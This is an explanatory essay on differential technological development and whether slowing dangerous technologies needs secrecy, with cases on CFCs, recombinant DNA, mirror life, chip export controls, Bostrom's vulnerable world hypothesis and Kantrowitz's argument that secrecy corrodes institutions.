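Bostrom's old argument still has some force. *Differential technological development some early thinking* builds a simple model from survey results and finds that faster progress in AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes. But the model gives the opposite answer with different values for some parameters that are very hard to estimate. Sandberg describes the question as widely debated and adds that there may be risks that even a superintelligence could not handle. Nielsen has gradually come to think it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for protective work, which he finds unsettling. So people who accept differential technological development can disagree completely about whether to hurry or delay AI, which may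 be the most important technology of all.

Nielsen links the change of opinion since 2002 to a shift in public worries. Many people then worried about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and now the reverse is true. People tend to judge a danger as likelier when examples come easily to mind, and he wonders how much this determines which technologies they call protective. Anyone drawing up a list today could be making the same mistake with current fears.

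Bostrom argued that surveillance could make necessary regulations easier to enforce. He knew dictators could use it too, and favoured the writer David Brin's proposal of two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has considered whether someone could design a provably beneficial kind, but calls the idea speculative.

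Barnett and Scher see some uses for surveillance in a world where many people have access to advanced AI. Monitoring DNA synthesis, for example, could reduce some biological risks with few drawbacks. To limit abuse, they suggest using AI systems as monitors and then wiping their memories. But they also list a stable, global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid. The same surveillance system could make an engineered pandemic less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. Judging whether it is protective requires specifying which risk it protects against and comparing the two effects.

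### The Collingridge dilemma

Some of this uncertainty will disappear as people gain experience with a technology, but by then it may be too late to do much. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain this difficulty partly by entrenchment, meaning that a mature technology is hard to reshape.

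Sandberg gives a good example of how people can fail to see a technology's military use early on. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev was working in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

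People can also mistake a dangerous technology for a protective one. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Nielsen cites this as a case of the market reducing risk, though not eliminating it. By the definitions in the previous section, CFCs were a substitute technology, and a supporter of the strategy would have had good reason to speed up their development. CFCs later turned out to damage the ozone layer, and the world had to replace them too.

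Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, rather than try harder to predict the future. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options open and, where nobody knows what a mistake would cost to fix, preferring options with low fixed costs. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. A country that builds many small power plants may pay more for its electricity, but it can close one without much loss.

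This is sensible advice for electricity, but it fits existential risk less well. A cheap method of making a deadly virus would have low fixed costs and need no specialised infrastructure, but no government could withdraw it once enough people knew how it worked. Collingridge's test measures how easily the people using a technology could give it up, whereas with a weapon it matters more whether everyone else could force them to.

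### Where judgement is easier

Some technologies are easier to classify than Nielsen's five. He accepts that it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology increases or decreases risk, and gives aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as examples. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly negative. Even these examples call for some caution, because builders once valued asbestos for not burning, and it is on Nielsen's own list of products that people introduced as miraculous with relatively little pushback.

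Nielsen replies that the strategy is supposed to help with the long-run effects of new technologies, where the answers are much less clear. Sandberg suggests some conditions under which even these effects are foreseeable. A risk is easier to anticipate when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell long before the first atomic bomb that nuclear weapons would be more destructive. It also helps when a technology improves in small steps, as with the falling cost of reading DNA, or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects, as with cars.

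Sandberg expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed. This may explain why superintelligence and surveillance are so contentious. Bostrom chose them because they could affect so many risks, which also makes their overall effect very hard to estimate.

It is often easier to tell whether a technology reduces a specific risk than whether it is good for the world. Sandbrink and colleagues propose changing the timing of technologies "to reduce a specific risk", which requires only the easier judgment. For example, large quantum computers would be able to break nearly all current encryption, and new encryption methods that resist them clearly reduce this danger. A funder can support these methods without deciding whether cryptography is good for the world. Sandberg considers the race to deploy them a clear example of the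 strategy.

The same approach can distinguish a safer version of a technology from a more dangerous one. Researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that a live virus would carry from one animal to another. Sandberg points out that these would be cheap but pose obvious biosecurity risks. Delivering the vaccine without a virus could achieve the same end more safely. A funder could back the safer method without settling Nielsen's question about vaccines in general.

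Narrow questions leave out some important effects, though. A missile shield clearly reduces the harm from a given number of incoming missiles, but judging whether it makes a war more likely requires considering how other people will respond.

Classification doesn't have to be perfect either. In the previous section's invented example, a 20-year vulnerable period carried a total risk of about 33 per cent. Suppose a funder backs a project that will shorten that period by five years if it is protective and lengthen it by five years if it is not. The total risk becomes about 26 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, so the funder needs to be right only about half the time to reduce risk on average. But if a mistake would lengthen the period by 15 years, the risk after a mistake is about 51 per cent, and the funder has to be right at least 71 per cent of the time. Rough judgements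 may therefore be good enough where people can notice and undo their mistakes quickly.

### Who gets to check the classification

Nielsen recommends regularly reassessing whether a line of work is protective, using independent evaluations from diverse sources. He also suggests trying prediction markets and studying past technologies to find out which had surprising consequences. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advised governments to get better at assessing emerging technologies early and to involve the public in deciding which values should guide them.

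Re-evaluation depends on evidence, which arrives much faster for some harms than for others. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed within a year. Other manufacturers paid close attention and soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen thinks markets handle safety well when, as in this case, the danger is immediate and obvious to the customer. They do much worse when harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Most dangers that concern long-termists are of this second kind, so somebody has to look for the evidence.

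The people who know most about a technology are not always the best judges of its dangers. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. According to Genus and Stirling, he believed that dogmatism thrives where scrutiny is hidden, too light or done by people who cannot take an independent view. A few experts may also come to dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of Kehoe, a leading authority on lead in the environment, came to determine a safe exposure limit that was wrong. Collingridge expected experts to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with scientists advocating different policies.

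Critics can correct a judgment about whether a technology is protective or dangerous only if they can see the facts behind it. Collingridge listed bureaucratic secrecy among the things that stop people from discovering experts' biases. This is a problem for any agency that tries to delay a dangerous technology by keeping the research secret, because outsiders would need that research to show that the agency had delayed the wrong technology.

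Letting outside critics see research also carries a danger. Soviet censors had access to Ufimtsev's work but misjudged it. Because he was free to publish, American engineers saw its value and used it to help build a bomber.

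## How can a technology be slowed, and which methods need secrecy?

Bradshaw's objection assumes that slowing a technology requires secrecy. Whether it does depends largely on what a would-be builder still lacks. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude atomic bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that a physicist who read the interview later worked out such a design. Nielsen thinks we are fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make the material and that governments control its distribution under a treaty. As long as both remain true, governments can hold back bomb-makers by openly guarding plutonium. They would have to keep the design secret if it were all that builders lacked.

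### Seven methods, from open to secretive

The table orders seven methods roughly by how much concealment and surveillance they demand.

| Method | What people withhold | What they need to hide | Whom they need to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding choices | Money | Nothing | Their own grant holders |
| Liability and regulation | Profit or permission | Little besides trade secrets | Companies |
| Public moratoria | Their own work | Nothing | One another |
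| Export controls | Machines and materials | Some intelligence and licensing decisions | Exporters and their customers |
| Restraint in publishing | Particular results | Those results | Authors and editors |
| Classification | Whole lines of research | The research, and sometimes the reason for hiding it | Everyone with access |
| Monitoring of individuals | The freedom to act unobserved | Sometimes the reason for the monitoring | Possibly everyone |

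Funders can slow a technology by turning down projects, which needs no secrecy. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests that funders and ethics committees should ask whether a project's hoped-for results would later make bioterrorism possible for less skilled people. But another funder may pay for the project instead.

Liability makes developers pay for harm afterwards, while regulation sets conditions beforehand. Both tend to bring information into the open, because courts and regulators have to find out what a product does. Like liability, the tax Nielsen suggests for artificial intelligence would charge companies for the harm their models cause. But no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries long-termists, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make companies careful enough.

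The order is only rough, because surveillance can sometimes replace secrecy. If inspectors could track every gram of uranium, governments would have less reason to hide bomb designs.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the chemicals that had replaced ammonia in refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but worldwide controls took much longer. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

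The treaty took effect in 1989. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened the schedule as substitutes improved, eventually agreeing to end nearly all production by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Richer countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

None of this required secrecy. Chemical companies still know how to make CFCs. The treaty restricts production and trade, and scientists can check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Measuring the air is far less intrusive than watching people, and anyone with the right instruments can repeat the measurements.

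The treaty probably deserves most of the credit for ending the use of CFCs. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and about two thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065. Without the treaty, the loss would probably have been smaller than that, since some countries had already begun to act and more would surely have followed as the damage became obvious. But a company that stops using a cheap chemical on its own risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and the treaty largely removed that risk.

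Bostrom counts the treaty as a success, which fits his earlier remark that an imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. The illegal producers in China delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

A moratorium is a pause in work that people could already do. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and to copy the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give a common gut bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

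In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other gave them DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that a few experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, used this advice to write rules for the scientists it funded. It began to relax the rules within about three years.

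The full pause lasted about seven months, though some experiments waited much longer. The letter almost certainly caused the delay, because scientists already had the methods and were keen to use them. It is less clear whether the delay made anyone safer. Researchers have since done this kind of work on a vast scale without the disasters Berg and his colleagues feared, so the experiments were probably less dangerous than they looked. But the pause gave people time to develop weaker bacteria and write rules, which would have been very useful if the danger had been real.

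Openness also let other people take part in the decision. Journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. This is close to what Kantrowitz meant by openness, since citizens who were not biologists learned enough to make a public decision.

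The pause depended on a small profession whose members mostly knew one another and relied on public money. It could not stop people who worked in secret. The participants at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda at a time when the Soviet Union was building up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

### Mirror life

Biologists warned about mirror life much earlier, and it does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) explains that immune systems, predators and most medicines are adapted to the natural forms, so mirror bacteria might evade them, spread through the natural world and irreversibly harm people, animals and plants.

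On 12 December 2024, *Science* published a warning from 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, who called for a halt to the creation of such bacteria. A 299-page technical report accompanied it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, scientists had until then mostly discussed the danger in small private meetings. They presumably wanted to check their reasoning before going public.

They could do so without much risk because someone who read a description of the danger would still be a long way from making a working organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports the scientists' estimate that mirror life was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

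The scientists who gave the warning included some of the people most likely to do the work. Several had hoped to create mirror organisms before they studied the risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe that nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a global moratorium, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for governments to regulate the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible.

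Nobody can yet say how much the warning has delayed mirror life, because it was at least ten years away anyway. The warning seems to have ended some projects, but the research that would make a mirror cell possible continues. Chemists still make individual mirror molecules, which could be valuable as drugs because they last longer in the body, and biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", according to BBC Science Focus. If so, the moratorium will depend on persuading more people every year.

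The danger is also uncertain. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, even if it helps the bacterium evade the immune system. But nobody can safely test this by releasing a mirror bacterium, and RAND's researchers argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. An adaptive speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's would therefore be little use here, because the regulator might learn how dangerous the bacteria are only after it was too late.

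In July 2026 RAND published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life, which rejects secrecy. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the argument that secrecy would be "infeasible and destabilizing" because scientists all over the world have the skills and can get the materials, whereas transparency helps rivals trust one another. If American officials classified research on mirror bacteria, for example, Chinese officials might suspect a weapon and start a programme of their own, so secrecy might speed up the dangerous technology. The strategy asks the United States to work with China first, sharing its assessments of the risk, and to add monitoring and verification.

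### Chip-making machines

Export controls work best when very few companies make the product a government wants to restrict. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. In 2018 American officials began pressing for restrictions on its sales to China, at first in private. The Dutch government let an export licence for one of these machines lapse in 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines. Nielsen noted that the restrictions were still in place in 2024.

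No Chinese company has been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet machine, but the controls have slowed Chinese chip-making less than this might suggest. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a chip that a Chinese company had made using older equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC had started mass-producing chips of that generation in 2018, so China was about five years behind. The controls probably explain only part of the gap, because Chinese chip-makers were behind before the controls began.

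Several people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage was enormous, and he thought it might take well over a decade to match. They confidently gave him different explanations, which makes it hard to guess how long the advantage will last or which other technologies have a similar bottleneck. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. If that is right, a fairly open restriction in one country can lead to more secrecy in another.

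Controls on knowledge have a worse record. In the 1970s and 1980s several American agencies tried to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption, an effort Bostrom cites as a failure. A chip-making machine is about the size of a bus and needs specialist engineers to keep it running, whereas anyone who understands an encryption method can write it down and pass it on.

### When knowledge is all a builder needs

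The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He later tried to persuade other physicists not to publish some of their work on nuclear fission, with partial success. Some resisted because they wanted to see their results in print, and others because they felt that openness was sacred in science.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Few of Szilard's colleagues would have listened if he had asked them to keep quiet without explaining why, but explaining would have spread the secret further.

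Suppose he had convinced the American government, and it had banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Officials could not have told the public why. Physicists who had lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly and shared the answer to impress their friends. Somebody who opposed the ban might have published the secret in protest. Even if every American had kept quiet, scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Bostrom therefore considers censorship a stopgap at best.

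Bostrom finds little encouragement in scientists' past attempts to censor themselves. The controversy over whether to publish some bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. A journal that rejects a dangerous paper cannot stop its author from sending it to another journal or posting it online. But he admits that the record may mislead us, since we would be less likely to hear about cases where censorship worked. Governments have gone further than scientists, by keeping patents secret in wartime and by classifying nuclear research.

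Bradshaw's premise is much more plausible here than for CFCs or mirror life. When a small group can turn a published idea into a weapon using ordinary materials, people who want to slow the weapon's development can do little except keep the idea secret or monitor everyone who might use it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks this is due to luck rather than care, and points out that a technology can't be uninvented.

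Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, and people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

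Some black balls would make mass destruction easy, but Bostrom also describes other kinds. A new weapon might give a country a strong reason to attack before its rival did. A technology might give millions of people a reason to do a little harm each, until the total became disastrous, as in a far worse version of global warming. Scientists might also cause a disaster by accident. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

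These dangers need different responses. Treaties can work when harm builds up slowly from many small acts, as it did with CFCs, because a few cheats do not matter much. But if nuclear weapons were easy to make, a few cheats could destroy cities. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000 people. He suggests that even halving their number might reduce the risk from weapons of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some weapons would need just one willing user.

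He concludes that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require extremely effective preventive policing. States would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings as they came in, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its economic output.

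Policing within countries would not stop governments from using a weapon themselves, and one country that refused to monitor its citizens could become a refuge for attackers. Bostrom therefore argues that the world would also need much stronger global governance, able to settle the most dangerous disputes between states and prevent wars between great powers. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he writes, one dominant superpower that could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, even without a democratic world government.

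Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the surveillance system after somebody discovers a black ball. Building it and winning political support for it might take many years, but a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused.

### Bostrom's own worries, and his critics

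Bostrom acknowledges that these powers would be dangerous. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. A harmful ideology or a special interest could capture a world government, which might then never let anyone try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

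He suggests some safeguards. A system could require permission from several independent groups before it operated, and show officials only the information they needed. Software might send a suspicious recording, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them voted for an investigation. But he admits that well-meaning people might build a system with flaws that appeared only later, or that other governments might copy it without the safeguards. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason to want these powers, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is, but he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

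*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends political liberty and fast technological progress against this argument. It suggests that every black ball probably has an antidote somewhere in the urn. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment might defeat bioterrorism without anyone having to spy on laboratories. If so, people should draw many balls at once, because that gives the antidote a better chance of arriving no later than the danger.

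Drawing more balls at once may help only a little. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 9 in 99 chance that both balls come out together, so the black ball comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Drawing faster helps more if civilisation can survive for a while without the antidote, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models. But the essay's case for confidence in antidotes rests partly on the assumption that the world will be safe once people have invented everything. Bostrom doesn't accept this, because he thinks attackers might keep the advantage even then.

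The essay is more convincing about how restrictions can go wrong, using Bostrom's own example of enriching uranium with lasers. Companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want to generate electricity, would probably obey a ban, while North Korea would be much more likely to ignore it. The ban would then hold back peaceful uses more than military ones. But it could still help, because a weapons programme would have less to copy if companies never perfected the method.

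The essay also argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. In many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed people within their own borders, and a world government could do the same on a larger scale. To stay in power it would have to crush dissent, and it might suppress harmless inventions that threatened to create rival centres of wealth. It would also want weapons powerful enough to defeat any rebellion, so it might look for black balls itself. Bostrom assumes that a world government able to ban dangerous weapons would do so, but existing governments often fail to solve much easier problems, and many subsidise pollution.

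*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes Bostrom sound more extreme than he is. It quotes him as saying that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay correctly pointed out that he wrote this about a scenario in which one malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions of people. But this doesn't answer the essay's whole objection, because Bostrom also gives reasons for building surveillance capacity before anyone knows that such a weapon is possible.

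They disagree less in practice than they seem to. The essay accepts that modest international policing of nuclear weapons and other especially dangerous technologies could reduce risk. Bostrom also thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers. He warns that these would protect us against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

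### Keeping liberal values

Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that scientists should pursue open, aggressive basic research for ever. He wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society, including those of science, so he asks how such a society could strongly prioritise differential technological development without giving up its values.

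He also considered saying that such a society should "absolutely" prioritise it, or enforce it, but decided against this because he suspected it would lead to a culture that put safety above everything else and harmed itself in the long run. His wording leaves a lot open, as he admits, including how strong the priority should be and which liberal values a society must never give up. People who disagree about whether the government should be allowed to read private messages could all accept it.

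Nielsen would rather not rely on altruism, so he supports taxes on dangerous products and new ways of paying for shared benefits. These methods are compatible with an open society, but they would work poorly against someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

Nielsen's proposal for that problem is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of people's freedoms. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance agencies have operated with little outside oversight, because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He was also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, given how much the companies know about them. This is fairly weak evidence, because the people running Bostrom's system, unlike Apple, could imprison people, and Nielsen does not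 yet have a design that would stop them from abusing this power.

### How much of the premise survives

Slowing a technology does not always require secrecy. Governments phased out CFCs publicly, biologists publicly paused recombinant DNA research, and the campaign against mirror life relies mainly on public discussion. Bradshaw's objection therefore has little force against funding choices, regulation or public moratoria. It partly applies to export controls, since governments negotiate some of them in private and the targeted countries may respond with secret programmes. It applies most directly to restraint in publishing and to classification, which work by keeping people ignorant.

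Monitoring raises a different worry, about concentrated power. Even if a government explained a surveillance system to everyone and published all its rules, the people in charge would still have enormous power over everyone else. Some of Bostrom's milder suggestions raise the same worry on a smaller scale. For example, he would have a few closely watched companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine for making it. This might well make a pandemic less likely, but those companies and their regulators would have a lot of influence over which biologists could work. Nielsen is uneasy about a broader shift of power towards people who understand and build technology, which he thinks happens whenever the solution to a dangerous technology is more technology.

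The two worries can occur together. If officials cannot safely explain what they are looking for, citizens must accept the monitoring without being able to judge whether it is necessary. In Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons, the government would have to search homes for batteries and glass while hiding the reason for as long as it could.

Bradshaw's premise is therefore true only of a narrow class of technologies, but long-termists worry about that class a great deal. The Australian mousepox experiment may be an example. A funder who had foreseen the result could have openly turned the project down. Once the researchers had found a method for making the virus deadlier, the only way to slow the method's spread was to keep some of what they had learned secret.

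## Why might secrecy corrode the institutions that practise it?

Bradshaw took his argument from *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), a short essay that the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology, published as its Background No. 4. Kantrowitz tried to explain why open societies tend to do better than secretive ones in long rivalries. Much of his answer was that people in secret organisations gradually lose the ability to correct mistakes and resist corruption.

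Kantrowitz knew military technology well. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* describes how his experiments helped stop missile warheads burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere. He also founded a laboratory whose lasers later contributed to American missile defence. He accepted that armies need secrecy and surprise in wartime, and that a navy should hide its submarines. His essay is about developing military technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

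He warned that both sides of this debate are biased. Scientists tend to favour openness because they build their careers by publishing, while officials who handle secrets gain status from their access and tend to see publication as a threat.

Kantrowitz took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who said that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". Publishing research helps a country's rivals, but Bohr believed that it helps a democracy more. Kantrowitz's historical evidence was that during the industrial revolution, technology advanced fastest in western Europe and America, where openness was greatest. This is weak evidence, because those countries had many other advantages, and the Soviet Union later launched the first satellite despite being extremely secretive. Kantrowitz's explanation of how secrecy does harm is more useful, since people can examine it without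 settling why the West became rich.

### Why secret projects keep their mistakes

Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science progresses by trial and the elimination of error. People try out a new idea, and then others look for errors in it. Kantrowitz thought secrecy interferes with both steps.

It is hard to get new ideas accepted anywhere, but especially in a hierarchy, where a superior can reject them. Inventors usually get round this by persuading people outside the hierarchy first. For example, an engineer whose boss dislikes her design could publish it, and the boss might reconsider if other laboratories adopted it. In a secret project, she could go to prison for publishing the design.

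Kantrowitz explained why errors survive by distinguishing ordinary errors from cherished ones. People can correct an ordinary error "without embarrassment to powerful people". A cherished error is one that powerful people want to protect for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. A slip in a calculation is usually an ordinary error. If a director has spent five years telling Congress that an engine will work, and it won't, that claim is a cherished error.

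When people are attached to an error, someone has to fight to get it corrected. In open science, critics can do this at conferences and in journals, and many of them have nothing to fear from the project's director. In a secret project, nearly everyone who knows enough to object also depends on the project for their job. Kantrowitz thought the dispute then becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins, even if both sides use scientific language.

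Kantrowitz gave no detailed example of a cherished error, but the historian William McNeill described what may be one. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy secretly chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. McNeill blamed the secrecy for the choice of an inferior system, which he thought did the navy serious harm at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Other historians have disputed how inferior the system was.

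A panel of scientists advising the Pentagon had reached similar conclusions about secrecy well before Kantrowitz. Defense Science Board (1970) warned that classifying technical information could easily do "far more harm than good" by stifling criticism or frustrating researchers. The panel believed classified work was suffering because the people doing it were increasingly isolated and had little accountability to other scientists. Its members included Edward Teller, one of the main designers of the American hydrogen bomb, who surely cared about military strength.

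Kantrowitz expected these problems to matter most in ambitious projects. If engineers want to make an existing engine slightly lighter, they can plan most of the work in advance and will probably make few serious mistakes, so an organisation that can't admit error could still do quite well. Developing a new kind of weapon requires research and invention, so engineers will have to abandon some of their early ideas.

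But public scrutiny can discourage criticism. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members voiced fewer dissenting opinions, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. People may be more willing to question a powerful colleague when the discussion is private.

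A former schoolteacher replied to Bradshaw that other adults had hardly ever watched him teach. He thought this let teachers get away with laziness, lenient marking and bullying, but it also let him ignore pointless rules and do what he thought was right. Outside scrutiny can push people towards decisions that are easy to defend, even when other decisions would be better.

Kantrowitz's definition of openness answers much of this objection, because it covers information the public needs for its decisions, which rarely includes a transcript of every meeting. A laboratory could publish its test results and still let its engineers argue in private. An engineer's written doubts about a test would be a harder case. Publishing them might discourage other engineers from writing down theirs, but hiding them might protect a cherished error.

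### Waste, abuse and bad examples

Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy makes it easier to hide waste and wrongdoing. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order on national security information that barred officials from classifying anything to conceal crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz thought it absurd to order criminals not to conceal their crimes. He read the list of prohibited reasons as a short guide to the ways secrecy corrupts people.

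The order doesn't show how common these abuses were, but officials certainly committed some of them. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* reports that the US Air Force stamped "secret" on pictures of transport planes it had fitted with plush lounges for senior officers. It is hard to see how a foreign enemy could have used those pictures, but taxpayers might have questioned the spending.

Secrecy can also distort decisions that look purely technical. The leaders of a large government project need political allies, and the choice between two designs might determine whether money goes to Ohio or Texas. Choosing the worse design to please allies is much less risky in a secret project than in an open one, where outside scientists may notice the choice and ask why.

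The harm described so far could stay the same from year to year, but Kantrowitz argues that it gets worse because corruption "is a progressive disease". People learn by watching their colleagues that abusing secrecy is useful and goes unpunished. As more of them do it, the rules become harder to enforce, and the abuse spreads faster.

Suppose an official classifies a report on a failed test to protect his budget, and is later promoted. His deputy may well do the same when her own test fails. If an inspector eventually objects, the deputy can point to ten colleagues who have done it, including the inspector's boss. Punishing the first official would have been fairly easy, but now the inspector would have to take on most of the department. Bradshaw thinks this can make such decay very hard to reverse.

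This mechanism is plausible, but Kantrowitz gives little evidence of how fast it works. Bad habits spread through open organisations too, and good habits can also spread by example. His argument requires secrecy to make bad habits spread more than good ones, which depends partly on who can still see the secret work. An auditor or a parliamentary committee with access to secrets could punish the first official before the deputy copied him. According to Reason, Kantrowitz wanted a law to provide for independent reviews of secret work, so he seems to have thought that reviews could at least slow the decay, though the reviewers might eventually pick up the habits of the officials they review.

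### The missile-defence example

Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield. An attacker could try to defeat the shield by releasing many decoys along with the real warheads. If the shield couldn't tell them apart, it would waste interceptors on decoys and let many warheads through.

Kantrowitz accepted that the exact design of an American decoy should stay secret, because a rival who knew it could more easily recognise the decoy. But he saw a serious drawback in also hiding the basic research on how to make and detect decoys. Outsiders then could not check whether the programme's engineers had considered every trick an enemy might use, and much of the public argument over the shield was about that question.

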